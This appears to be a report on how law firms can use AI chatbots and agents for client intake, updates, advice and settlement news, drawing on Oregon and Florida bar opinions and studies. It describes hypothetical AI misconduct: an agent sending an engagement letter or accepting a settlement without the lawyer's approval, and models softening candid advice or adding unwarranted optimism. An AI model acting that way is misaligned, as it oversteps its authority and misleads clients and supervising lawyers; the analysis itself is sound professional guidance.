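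One exception in the Model Rules lets the rest of the firm represent the other side if the lawyer who received the information took reasonable measures to avoid learning more than was necessary to decide whether to take the case. The firm must also screen that lawyer from the matter in good time and promptly notify the prospective client in writing. Screening is hard if all the firm's lawyers can open every transcript, so the firm should restrict access until the names have cleared a conflict check. Oregon's bar also advises lawyers to add prospective clients to their conflict records promptly if they learn enough about them through a chatbot. A firm that records only the people it accepts as clients will miss the conflict if the other side contacts it later.

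### Deadlines, then facts

Because the van belonged to the city, the cyclist may have far less than the usual two years to act. In Oregon, for example, an injured person must generally notify a public body of the claim within 180 days. Neither bar's opinion covers deadlines at intake, but a lawyer who has taken on a client must find and meet that client's deadlines. A firm that invites people to describe their accidents also can't safely leave those descriptions unread.

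The chatbot should ask everyone the same few questions before it asks for a full account: when the events happened, whether a court or public body has sent anything, what date is on it, and whether a public body was involved. Visitors who give up halfway will at least have answered these. Letting a language model decide whether to ask them is risky. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) found that a model screening tenants for legal aid could miss hints such as "I need help fighting this in court", which suggested that a trial date might already be set.

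The system also has to act on the information it collects. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) tested a tool that matches people with lawyers for the Oregon State Bar's referral service. In four of the test scenarios, the tool had information that a state agency had scheduled a hearing but still classified the matter as an ordinary employment dispute. A fixed rule that alerts a person whenever a prospective client mentions a hearing or a court paper would catch cases like these. Meanwhile, the chatbot can send a warning that a lawyer has approved for all prospective clients: "Some time limits are only weeks long. Don't wait for our reply before speaking to another lawyer."

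When the chatbot asks about the facts, Florida's bar would apply the limits that it set for human non-lawyers in an older opinion. Non-lawyers may conduct a first interview if they identify themselves as non-lawyers, ask questions only to obtain facts, and refer legal questions to the lawyer. They may not give advice about the matter or the representation agreement. A chatbot can break the last limit without discussing the accident, for example by telling the cyclist that the fee clause is standard and she needn't worry about it. NWSidebar points out that an AI system that quotes a fee may also create contractual problems, which the ethics rules don't cover.

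People often leave out essential details of their case when nobody asks for them. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each and then describe them from memory, as the plaintiff, to a legal assistant. The eight without legal training included 68.1% of the details that experts had marked as essential, compared with 86.6% for the eight law students. The two groups wrote descriptions of similar length, so the gap came mainly from which details they chose to mention.

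The researchers then tested whether language models could draw out missing facts. They built 432 incomplete consultations from Chinese civil judgments and had another model play the client. In one test, they instructed each of ten models to ask for clarification and allowed it up to two attempts. In 25.83% of the consultations, even the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked no relevant question that the client could answer. In a further test, three models were worse at predicting the judgment after clarification that missed the essential facts than after no clarification. The consultations were artificial and the law was Chinese, so an American firm shouldn't expect the same percentages. But the test was easier than real intake in one respect, because the researchers had told the models that something was missing.

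Steenhuis and Harvey's results suggest that a firm should not leave it to a model to decide when to ask about subjects such as domestic violence. They wrote 200 short enquiries, each with a hidden fact that should change the kind of lawyer the person needs. In one, a person complains of a painful knee but doesn't mention injuring it while stocking shelves at work. A second model judged that the tool's follow-up questions drew out the hidden fact in 138 enquiries (69%). Among those 138, the answers corrected 18 wrong classifications and changed only four right ones to wrong. But the tool asked a question that would reveal domestic violence in only two of the 20 enquiries about it. Someone who wants to separate from a partner may not mention that the partner has cut off access to their bank account, and may not think of it as abuse. Family law protocols recommend asking everyone about violence,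 and Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of questions for such subjects.

An intake tool can ask too many questions, since the firm has to protect every answer. Escher and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots sometimes asked for sensitive information they didn't need, including in immigration conversations, where disclosure could be dangerous. European Union data protection law requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Firms can collect too much out of habit. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford student team that found its eviction tool was storing tenants' names, addresses and income. The team had collected these details because intake forms usually do, and it removed the fields.

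Another Stanford team found that its chatbot could lose facts it had already collected. In a long interview, the model might lose a tenant's early request, such as permission to keep an emotional support animal, and then draft a fluent letter that omitted it. To prevent this, the team had the system save each important fact in a separate record during the conversation and write the letter from that record. An intake system needs the same precaution. If the cyclist mentions the city's logo on the van in her second message and then spends twenty minutes discussing her wrist, the lawyer's summary must still include the logo.

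### How a chat can create a client

The cyclist can acquire rights against the firm in two stages. First, she can become a prospective client without speaking to anyone, because a chat with software can count as a consultation. Florida's bar quotes the official comment to its rule, under which a consultation is likely if someone responds to a lawyer's invitation to submit information about a possible case and the invitation lacks clear warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations. A person who sends details in response to a page that only lists the firm's experience and contact information has not consulted anyone. An intake chatbot invites information, so a firm should assume that nearly everyone who answers the chatbot's questions is a prospective client.

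A prospective client becomes an actual client if she reasonably believes that she is one. The Oregon State Bar takes this test from *In re Weidner*, a 1990 decision of the state's Supreme Court, and Florida's bar describes a similar test that applies "regardless of the lawyer's intent". Oregon also requires objective facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief, and a chatbot's messages can easily supply them. "Don't worry, we'll take it from here" arguably implies that the firm has taken her case, while "Thank you, someone will contact you about whether we can help" leaves that undecided. Language models tend to produce friendly sentences like the first, and Florida's bar warns lawyers to be wary of an "overly welcoming" chatbot for this reason.

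If the relationship exists, the firm owes her competence, diligence and communication from that evening, although nobody there has heard of her. If her notice period then expires, the firm may have missed a client's deadline. Both bars call for clear disclaimers, which help by making it less reasonable to believe that a relationship exists. But disclaimers don't settle the matter if the rest of the conversation contradicts them. For example, a visitor might tick a box marked "no lawyer-client relationship" and then read "we'll take it from here", a contradictory message that is both more recent and more personal.

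An AI agent can take actions as well as write ill-judged sentences. Oregon's bar explains how one could send the unwanted engagement letter mentioned earlier. A lawyer gives the system the goal "engage a person to become a client". The system divides this into smaller jobs and creates an agent for each: one gathers the person's information, another drafts an engagement letter, and a third enters the details in the firm's records. If one of these agents determines that sending the letter would advance the goal, it may send it without consulting the lawyer. The system hasn't malfunctioned, because sending the letter does serve the lawyer's goal and the lawyer didn't reserve the decision to send it. Telling the agent to "prepare a file for a lawyer's decision" would be safer, but a firm shouldn't rely on wording alone when it can withhold the agent's access to outgoing email.

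### Review afterwards, approval beforehand

Oregon's bar asks for prompt review of most of the conversation afterwards, rather than a lawyer's approval of every reply before the cyclist reads it. It asks for a person to be involved beforehand only at certain points.

| Event | When a person should be involved | What the Oregon State Bar advises |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot talks to a prospective client | Promptly afterwards | The system notifies a responsible lawyer automatically, and the lawyer can review the conversation |
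| The chatbot misstates something | Promptly afterwards | The lawyer reviews all communications and corrects mistakes |
| The firm is about to take the person on | Before the relationship forms or goes any further | The lawyer interviews the person |
| An AI agent is about to act by itself | Before the act | The lawyer approves it |

In the first review, the firm has to determine whether the conversation created a lawyer-client relationship or triggered other duties, and whether to proceed with the case or tell the person that it won't. A footnote lets lawyers delegate this review to staff "with appropriate training". The passage on correcting misstatements has no such footnote and refers to the lawyer reviewing all communications. A firm could satisfy both passages by having a trained paralegal read every transcript the next morning and mark those that need the most attention, then having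 a lawyer read them all but spend the most time on the marked ones. Having the lawyer read only the marked transcripts would be more practical for a busy firm, but it would fall short of the bar's literal advice.

A lawyer can miss an inquiry because the alert goes to a shared inbox that nobody checks at weekends, or because the system sends one only when a visitor presses "submit". A visitor who types a full account and closes the window before submitting may still be a prospective client, so the alert should depend on what the firm has received, not on whether she finished the form. The lawyer also needs access to the conversation. Oregon's bar says that lawyers must understand how they can monitor and change a chatbot's responses, which rules out a product whose vendor won't provide transcripts.

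Florida's bar reached a similar position on review by a different route. Its draft said that a lawyer "must always review" the work of generative AI, but no firm could review each of a live chatbot's replies before it is sent. The final version requires review in situations similar to those where a lawyer would review a non-lawyer assistant's work. Florida's rule on assistants refers to "a person", so the bar applies it to AI only by analogy. Oregon's bar, as NWSidebar reads it, focuses on supervising the company that provides the chatbot, which leads to practical questions about the vendor's security, its references and the other companies whose software the product relies on. A Florida lawyer might ask whether a new and overconfident assistant could safely do the task. Both approaches are useful, and a firm can combine them.

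The interview before engagement comes from Oregon's Rule 7.3(a), which forbids a lawyer to solicit work from someone the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, is in no physical, emotional or mental state to exercise reasonable judgement in hiring a lawyer. On the night of the accident the cyclist may be in pain and on strong medication. A person talking to her might hear it in her voice, but a chatbot receives only short, misspelled answers. The rule arguably doesn't apply, because she came to the website herself, but that argument is weaker if the chatbot presses her to sign that night, and weaker still if an agent texts her the next morning. The interview protects her whether or not the rule applies, but only if the lawyer does more than read her answers back and ask for a signature, which would reveal little about her state of mind. If she seems distressed during the chat, the system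 should hand her over to a person without waiting for the interview.

### Why a refusal needs a person

Declining a case is harder to automate than it looks. The firm takes on no work, but most refusals depend on somebody applying rules to facts. Telling someone "You have no claim" is legal advice. "We don't take cases against public bodies" involves less law, but the chatbot must first work out whether the right defendant is a public body. Income limits for legal aid are largely arithmetic, but Steenhuis and Westermann note that programmes also assess eligibility using terms such as the "severity" of a tenant's need for repairs.

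When staff at Oregon's referral service tried out the tool that Steenhuis and Harvey studied, they raised the example of an applicant who wants their mother's ex-husband to leave her home, where she is letting him live. Staff doubted that the applicant had any right to remove him. They may well be right, but an intake worker could also ask whether the mother feels safe, and the answer might show that she needs a lawyer herself. Steenhuis and Harvey noted that screening the applicant out automatically could raise ethical concerns.

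A lawyer's casual refusal of a case can create liability. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman had asked a lawyer about her husband's paralysis after hospital treatment. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case and didn't mention the deadline for suing. She relied on this, and by the time she consulted another lawyer, the deadline had passed. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a malpractice verdict of about $650,000 against the firm, although the firm had never agreed to take the case or charged her. A court could reach the same result under existing doctrine if the firm's chatbot gave the opinion.

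Wrongly turning away a prospective client can do far more harm than wrongly passing one on. If the system wrongly passes the cyclist on as a suitable client, a paralegal spends perhaps twenty minutes finding out that she isn't. If it wrongly tells her on day 170 that the firm can't help because her claim is too weak, she may assume she has no case and stop looking for a lawyer. On day 181 her claim against the city may be gone. The firm would probably never learn of the mistake, because people it has turned away rarely come back to report one.

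A person should therefore make the decision to decline, and the firm should put it in writing. Oregon's bar asks lawyers to tell the prospective client that no relationship will follow but doesn't specify a letter. A letter is easier to prove later, and the prospective client can show it to the next lawyer. It should say that the firm is not acting, that it has not judged the strength of the claim (unless a lawyer has), and that a time limit may be running. Giving the actual deadline would help the cyclist most, but a wrong date could be worse than none, so a lawyer should include it only after checking. Once a person has decided to decline, software can send a standard letter that contains no such specifics.

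If the firm accepts a client, it should send the engagement letter after the interview and a lawyer's approval. If the firm works for a share of the damages, as is common in injury cases, Rule 1.5 requires a written fee agreement that the client signs.

### How accurately AI screens applicants

Steenhuis and Westermann provide the clearest figures on wrong refusals. They built an intake tool for tenants in Missouri with four legal aid programmes and tested it on the rules of three. They wrote 16 tenants' stories with ChatGPT's help and decided whether the correct first response to each story, under each programme's rules, was to accept, refuse or ask a question. They ran the 48 combinations of story and programme through eight models, which gave 384 results. Each error rate below is a percentage of the results in which that error was possible.

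| Error | Results | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refused someone it should have accepted or questioned | 3 | 2% |
| Accepted someone it should have refused or questioned | 49 | 20% |
| Asked a question when it could have decided | 83 | 24% |

The low rate of wrong refusals is encouraging, but it partly reflects the instructions, which were written mainly to avoid them. Depending on the model, the tool refused only 28% to 76% of the applicants whom the rules excluded. A tool that accepted everyone would have made no wrong refusals, but it would have saved the staff no time. Only 23 of the 48 combinations could have produced a wrong refusal, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, gave the right first response 81% of the time, but the researchers had refined their instructions on that model.

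The researchers also had a managing attorney at one of the programmes read 11 full conversations between the tool and a simulated tenant who gave information a little at a time. She judged the overall result correct in 73% and found that the tool had missed useful follow-up questions in 63%, yet she gave it the highest satisfaction rating. The researchers suggest that she wanted enough detail to decide whether to take the case, while the tool was meant only to identify people who might qualify and send them on. The tool told applicants that they "probably" did or did not qualify and gave everyone the programme's phone number, so a wrong refusal was less final than it would be from a tool that just ended the conversation.

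These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably apply the written rules better. It is less certain that they would ask for the right facts, given the results in *LexPilot* with much newer models. Steenhuis and Westermann thought the errors were similar to those a human intake worker might make, but they had not yet tested human workers on the same cases.

Automated intake should be compared with the existing system, which also turns people away. The Stanford Legal Design Lab, which worked on housing intake with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, reports that many eligible people get no help because staff can't handle all the calls. A caller who hangs up after an hour on hold has in effect been refused without anyone hearing the case. An automated system that answers at once and passes doubtful cases to staff could leave fewer eligible people without help, even if it makes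 mistakes that a good paralegal wouldn't.

In the more recent trial that Hagan and Al Haider describe, students tried to keep this benefit while removing the worst risk. They designed a telephone system to take callers through a housing intake of more than 100 questions in English or Spanish. The first version could tell callers at the end that they didn't qualify. The team replaced that message with a provisional flag for a person to check, partly because callers who sense that a machine is about to reject them may start giving false answers. The report gives no error rates, and none of the class's tools was ready for wide release in summer 2026.

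Its account of the testing is still useful. The team tried the system on invented callers and then on volunteers, but they discovered a premature rejection, a misrouted case and a breakdown in the Spanish version only when the legal aid organisation's own paralegals used it. The students also concluded that turning away an eligible caller should count as an outright failure rather than a score to average with voice quality. A firm testing its own intake system can do the same, and should include some test callers who have only days left to act.

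## Updates, advice and bad news during a matter

Once the firm accepts the cyclist as a client, most messages she receives will be routine. Software can send many of them by itself, but its likely mistakes depend on how it produces the text.

### Reminders, document requests and status updates

Software can use details from the case file to fill in a template, such as "Your medical examination is on [date] at [time]." A language model can instead read the file and write the whole message. Either method can give the cyclist a wrong date.

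Suppose the doctor moves the client's examination from 12 June to 19 June. A paralegal saves the doctor's email but forgets to update the date field, so the template fills in the old date and the client goes to the clinic a week early. A language model might find the email and give the right date. But the file also contains 26 June, when the doctor's report is due, and the model may use that date instead. It may also add a detail that isn't in the file, such as "You can reschedule up to 24 hours in advance", because many appointment reminders contain a similar sentence.

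Template errors tend to repeat. If someone links the template to the wrong field, every client gets a wrong date, but the firm can trace and correct the mistake once. A model's errors are less consistent. The model may handle two hundred files correctly and then confuse the dates in the next one, so a successful test gives the firm less assurance. Published error rates for client updates are hard to find, so this comparison is based on how the two methods work.

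Overly hopeful updates are harder to spot than wrong dates. Templates can produce them when one status label covers too many situations. For example, a firm might label every case "In negotiation" once the insurer replies, and attach the sentence "Good news: we are now negotiating your settlement." A cyclist with a claim against a van driver would then get this message even if the insurer had written only to deny that the driver was at fault.

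A language model can add optimism when it summarizes a lawyer's notes for a client. Suppose the lawyer's note of a phone call reads, "Adjuster will look again at lost wages. Doubt they'll move much." The model writes, "The insurer is reconsidering your lost wages, and we hope to have an improved offer soon." The first half of that sentence is accurate, but the second half leaves out the lawyer's doubt and adds a hope the lawyer never expressed. Instructing the model to sound warm and reassuring makes this more likely.

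According to the Law Gazette, David Howorth of the document software company Avvoka has called invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. Anyone with the doctor's email can check a date in the same way. But nobody can look up in a database whether "we hope to have an improved offer soon" is misleading, and the cyclist may borrow money relying on it.

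A firm can combine the two methods. The model writes the plain-language explanation, while ordinary software inserts dates, names and amounts from fields that a person has checked. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports a similar division in visa assessments at the English law firm Lawfairy, where fixed rules determine the legal conclusions and generative AI only supports the interface.

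Automated updates should also leave predictions to the lawyer. A useful update might read: "We wrote to the insurer on 3 May and have had no reply. We will chase it on 24 May and write to you again by 31 May." The cyclist then knows what the firm has done and when she will hear next, even though there is no progress to report. The update also commits the firm to two dates, so the system should put both in somebody's diary.

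Document requests can involve legal judgement. A standard list for injured clients includes medical bills and pay slips. A language model can tailor the list by leaving out pay slips for a retired client, but it may also request ten years of the cyclist's medical records when her claim concerns only her wrist. A phrase such as "Just send the photos that help your case" could lead her to delete other photos that she may have a duty to keep as evidence. It is safer for a lawyer to approve a set of possible requests and let the model choose among them.

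Some vendors want clients to get answers on demand. *Firms can cash in on clients' AI itch* (Neilson, 2026) reports a proposal for law-firm-branded chatbots that support clients around the clock. If the cyclist asks such a chatbot how her case is going and it writes a new summary, all the risks described above apply, and nobody has time to review the summary before she reads it. The chatbot could instead repeat the last update that a person approved and give its date.

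### What advice requires of a lawyer

Clients sometimes reveal a legal problem while discussing something else, without knowing that they need advice. The cyclist might answer a reminder with "Can't do Thursday, the insurance lady is coming to record my statement." A scheduling system would offer her Friday, but a lawyer would phone her immediately because what she says in the recording could damage her claim.

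Under the official comment to Rule 2.1 of the Model Rules, which covers the lawyer as adviser, lawyers generally need not give advice until a client asks for it. But a lawyer who knows that the client plans something likely to have serious legal consequences may have to give advice unasked. It is debatable whether a lawyer "knows" what only the software has read. To reduce the risk of a dispute over this, a firm can have the system pass to a person any client reply that does more than accept, decline or move an appointment.

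Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Even if an AI draft is accurate, the lawyer may not have met this duty or the duty to explain under Rule 1.4.

Independent judgement requires the lawyer to reach her own view. She may start from an AI draft, as she might from a junior colleague's memo, but she can easily approve a fluent recommendation without working through the problem. *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (Legal Futures, 2026) raises this concern about lawyers who stay responsible for judgements they may not have reasoned through. As one precaution, she can write down her recommendation and main reason before opening the draft, and she isn't ready to advise until she can do so.

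Candour can be difficult for language models because they tend to agree with people and soften criticism. Suppose the cyclist was riding without lights. Candid advice would be "A jury will probably blame you for part of this, and that could cut your damages by a third." A model might write "Lighting may be one of several relevant factors", which gives her no idea how much weaker her case is. Under the comment to Rule 2.1, lawyers should give candid advice even if the client may dislike it.

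Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who receives it. A lawyer on the phone can ask the cyclist what she plans to do next and find out if she has misunderstood. Sending written advice doesn't reveal a misunderstanding, and good prose may even hide it. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) found in *Objection Overruled!* that people in the UK were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source.

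In England and Wales, the binding code of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) similarly requires solicitors to give clients information in a way they can understand. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) adds that solicitors remain accountable for all advice to clients, even if they used AI to prepare it. The notice is not a rule, but solicitors who disregard it risk disciplinary action. It calls for "appropriate human oversight" in proportion to the risk and does not require a solicitor to deliver all advice personally, so firms have some freedom in how they use AI for advice.

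### Settlement offers and pleas

Rule 1.2 gives clients the right to decide whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. A comment to Rule 1.4 says that a lawyer must promptly tell the client the substance of a settlement or plea offer, unless the client has already said what is acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to respond.

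In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that defence lawyers have a constitutional duty to tell clients about formal plea offers that may be favourable to them. A prosecutor had offered Frye two plea deals, one with a recommended sentence of 90 days, but his lawyer didn't tell him and the offers expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and was sentenced to three years in prison. An automatic alert to the client could have prevented this mistake, though passing on an offer is different from explaining it.

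In *Lafler v. Cooper*, the client knew about a plea offer of 51 to 85 months but rejected it, allegedly because his lawyer had told him that prosecutors couldn't prove intent to murder, since he had shot the victim below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he received 185 to 360 months. An alert about the offer would have made no difference, because the lawyer's advice was wrong.

Suppose the insurer offers the cyclist $60,000 for her wrist and gives her until 30 June to answer. A one-sentence summary of the amount and deadline would be accurate but incomplete. She would receive $24,000 after paying her lawyer's one-third fee ($20,000), $3,000 in expenses and the $13,000 her health insurer can reclaim. She would also have to sign a release giving up any further claim from the accident, even if her wrist heals badly and needs surgery. To decide, she needs to know all this, as well as what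 a court might award, how long a trial would take, and what her lawyer recommends and why.

A language model could calculate the deductions if the file contained them. But some consequences of an offer appear in neither the offer nor the file. In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), a man who had lived lawfully in the United States for about forty years pleaded guilty to a drug charge after his lawyer told him not to worry about his immigration status. The plea made his deportation almost certain. The Supreme Court held that a lawyer must tell a client when a plea carries a risk of deportation. An accurate summary of the prosecutor's offer could easily have left out that risk, because the offer need not mention immigration.

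In English civil cases, a claimant who refuses a formal "Part 36" offer and does no better at trial will usually be liable for the other side's later legal costs. If a summary of the offer gives only the amount, the client may not realise that refusing it carries this risk.

The client's priorities may also be missing from the file. The cyclist may be behind on her rent and prefer $24,000 this month to a larger sum in two years, or she may care most about getting the city to admit fault. Her lawyer learns this by asking, and the answer can change the recommendation.

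AI can still help before and after the conversation. It can alert the lawyer as soon as the offer arrives, list the deductions for the lawyer to check, and draft a letter afterwards recording the advice and the client's decision. It can also tell the client: "The insurer has made an offer. Your lawyer will phone you at 4 pm today to explain it. Please don't reply to the insurer before then." If the lawyer is away and the offer is about to expire, another lawyer needs to make the call.

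The system should not treat a client's reply as an acceptance. If the cyclist answers "OK great", she may mean only that four o'clock suits her. An AI agent that reads this as consent and emails the insurer could bind her to a settlement that is very hard to undo.

### Bad news and distress

Software can deliver bad news without anyone intending it. A client portal may notify clients whenever the system files a document. If an eviction order arrives at ten to six on a Friday, the tenant may open it before her lawyer has seen it. Her legal aid organisation can set the system to hold judgments and orders until a lawyer has tried to reach the client. The hold should last hours at most, because the time to appeal may be short.

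Evidence on AI in distressing messages comes mainly from outside the law. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied a WhatsApp crisis helpline in India where trained people wrote the replies and were not supposed to use AI. The researchers used a language model to search 75,777 conversations from May 2024 to March 2025 and found 1,157 (1.5%) in which clients suspected they were talking to AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

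Of these 1,157 clients, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they preferred AI. Most of the others expressed no clear preference. The language model also classified what the counsellor had done to prompt the suspicion. The most common identifiable cause it recorded was unanswered questions (17.9%), followed by repetitive replies (14.6%), impersonal replies (12.5%) and long delays (8.5%).

Reassurance from counsellors seemed to help. When they offered it, usually by saying that they were human, 803 of 975 clients (82%) became less suspicious or moved on. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered the client back to the original problem without answering the question, and only 87 clients (48%) moved on. The rest kept asking, became frustrated or left. The responses weren't assigned at random, so the counsellors who avoided the question may have had more difficult conversations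 to begin with. Some clients may also have been reacting to the helpline's automatic opening messages.

Legal clients usually know who their lawyer is and may have met them, so they may be less suspicious. But busy law firms also send slow, repetitive and impersonal replies. If the tenant asks whether she will lose her home and receives a standard paragraph on court procedure, she may conclude that nobody read her question, even if her lawyer typed it. A firm can also give the reassurance only if it is true. A lawyer who approved an AI draft can say "I read your message and approved this reply", but not "I wrote this myself."

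In an earlier experiment, *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's trast in an email depends on how they are told it was written. They wrote twelve emails: four product enquiries, four party invitations and four messages of sympathy after a pet's death. They showed all twelve to 147 online workers in three groups of 49. They told one group that the sender had written the emails, another that the sender had used smart auto-complete, and the third that an advanced AI system had written them for the sender. Participants answered three questions about trust for each email, on a scale from 1 to 5.

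| Type of email | Label: sender alone | Label: sender with auto-complete | Label: AI for the sender | Fall from sender to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product enquiry | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Sympathy for a pet's death | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 0.41 |

The AI label reduced trust overall. Trust fell most for the messages of sympathy, but the differences between the types of email were not statistically significant.

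The researchers also concluded that people trust an email more when it is more personal, even when they believe AI wrote it. This is weak support for using AI in personal messages, because the trust questions differed between types of email. For product enquiries, one question was whether the customer would buy the product; for messages of sympathy, one was whether the sender understood the loss. Comparing these scores doesn't show which type of email people trusted more.

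Liu and colleagues then interviewed ten university students who had taken the same survey. The students had judged the emails mostly by their content, and one had forgotten about the AI label. But all ten said it would be inappropriate to let an AI tool write highly personal emails by itself. One imagined taking a sentence of condolence to heart and later learning that the sender hadn't written it.

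The interviews suggest that a law firm's client may like a message when she reads it but resent it when she learns how the firm produced it. She might find out from the bill or the file, or by asking. But the participants were imagining emails from strangers, and the study predates the widespread use of ChatGPT. Also, unlike someone whose pet has died, a tenant who receives an eviction order has to act quickly, so she needs more than sympathy.

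### Kind words and a lawyer's presence

One argument for letting AI write difficult messages is that a lawyer between two hearings may send only "Motion denied. Call to discuss." A language model can turn this into a clear, considerate letter within seconds, in the client's first language if necessary. Research in other fields suggests readers would notice the improvement. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers who didn't know the source judged AI-assisted messages more human and empathetic than those written by people alone. Schneiders and colleagues cite a comparison in which people often preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for their quality and empathy.

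However, the advantage may depend on the reader not knowing that AI was involved. Both papers also cite research in which people rated messages or advice less favourably when they believed it was. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports a similar reaction to managers. Clients value a kind letter partly because somebody took the trouble to write it, so they may value it less if they learn that software produced it.

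A more practical objection is that a message can't respond to the client's reaction. When the lawyer phones the tenant about the eviction order, the tenant may go silent, ask whether her children will have to change schools, or say that she plans to ignore the order. The lawyer can respond to any of these and begin the appeal. The lawyer can also answer for what went wrong, which the tenant may want more than comfort.

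Some clients would rather not pay for a lawyer's time. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* describes a British television programme in which a trainee solicitor and Garfield, an AI-based law firm, each prepared court documents for a builder with an unpaid bill of £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had drafted which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder valued having "someone to speak to" but said he would choose the AI at that price.

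The builder's choice is reasonable for a small business debt, but it is weak evidence of what a tenant would want on the day she loses her home. When news is distressing and the client has to act on it, the lawyer should deliver it in conversation and be available to answer questions. AI can help the lawyer prepare for the call and draft the follow-up letter, where its better prose is most useful because the tenant will probably reread the letter several times.

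### How AI-based law firms divide the work

Garfield.Law, the firm in the television test, helps businesses in England and Wales recover debts of up to £10,000. Its regulator, the SRA, announced that Garfield.Law was the first purely AI-based firm authorised to provide regulated legal services there. According to the announcement, the system takes a step only with the client's approval, and it can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

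A client first uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the system checks whether the claim is too old, advises whether the client has a claim and looks into whether the debtor can pay. It can then prepare a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening court action for £7.50.

Garfield's founder, the solicitor Philip Young, has said that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out, and that he did this himself. The client's approval and the solicitor's check catch different errors. The client knows whether the invoice was for £4,500 or £5,400, but probably can't tell whether the claim form states a valid legal basis. A firm that relied only on the client's approval would therefore probably miss legal errors.

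Young's description covers documents that leave the firm but does not mention a solicitor checking the initial advice about whether the client has a claim. If the system gives that advice immediately, it is sending an automated message that applies law to the client's facts, and an American firm would struggle to reconcile that with the guidance from California and Alabama.

In June 2026, news outlets reported Garfield's first win at trial, in a freelance consultant's claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* explains that the system generated the letter before the claim, prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and prepared the bundle of documents for trial. Garfield then hired a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case, which depended on the terms of a spoken agreement.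 Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise".

Accounts differ on how much a lawyer supervised the earlier work. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw it. But Young says a solicitor checks every document, and the introduction to the American Arbitration Association's interview *Garfield Law* describes him as reviewing all the platform's outputs. Young has more direct knowledge of the work, but he has an interest in stressing supervision. The SRA's announcement doesn't settle the question, because it requires supervision and monitoring but doesn't specify that a solicitor must read each document.

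The arrangement may also change as the firm grows. Garfield says its clients have started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May. Young told Law360 that he was checking everything in the early days but expected to move to sampling, with a focus on higher-risk work. A solicitor would then no longer approve every letter before the debtor receives it. Young has told Legal Futures that he would hire more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to read. He expects defended claims, which make up about 2–5% of cases according to official figures, to need the most checking time.

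Young argues that the software cannot unlawfully conduct litigation, a reserved activity, because it is not a person under the relevant Act. The Court of Appeal has since held in *Mazur* (2026) that unauthorised people may carry out litigation tasks under an authorised person's direction, management, supervision and control, as RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports. The SRA's guidance, revised after the ruling, allows firms to use AI to support supervision but requires an authorised person to remain accountable for the process and the work, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*.

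Lawfairy places the lawyer later in the process and makes that step optional. For £149, it uses fixed rules to assess which of more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes fits an applicant, and it sets out the reasoning. The applicant can then pay separately for a solicitor from another firm. In November 2026, Rose described Lawfairy's first completed consumer case, in which a Swiss man's previous adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The assessment identified the right category, and Lawfairy referred him the same day to a solicitor, who found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application through to approval. This is a single success reported by the firm itself, but it also shows a risk in the design, because an applicant who stops after the £149 assessment may never learn of issues that a solicitor would have found.

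## Reviewing AI drafts before they are sent

Suppose the cyclist asks whether she can have her bicycle repaired, and the AI system drafts this reply: "Yes, go ahead. The insurer's engineer inspected the bicycle on 14 May, so you no longer need to keep it as it is." But the engineer emailed on 13 May to postpone the visit, and nobody from the insurer has seen the bicycle. The reply applies the law on evidence to her case, so a lawyer has to review it. A lawyer who reads only the draft will probably find it plausible and approve it, and a repair shop may then throw away the bent frame that shows how hard the van hit her.

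The client's protection depends on the catch rate, the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer notices and corrects. A lawyer with a duty to supervise the system's work needs some idea of this rate, but ordinary records don't reveal it because they show the errors reviewers corrected and don't distinguish drafts with missed errors from correct ones.

### What happened when doctors reviewed AI drafts

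The closest measurements come from medicine. Patients send questions through a hospital's website, AI drafts a reply, and a doctor sends it, edits it or writes a new one. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the doctors' edits removed the errors.

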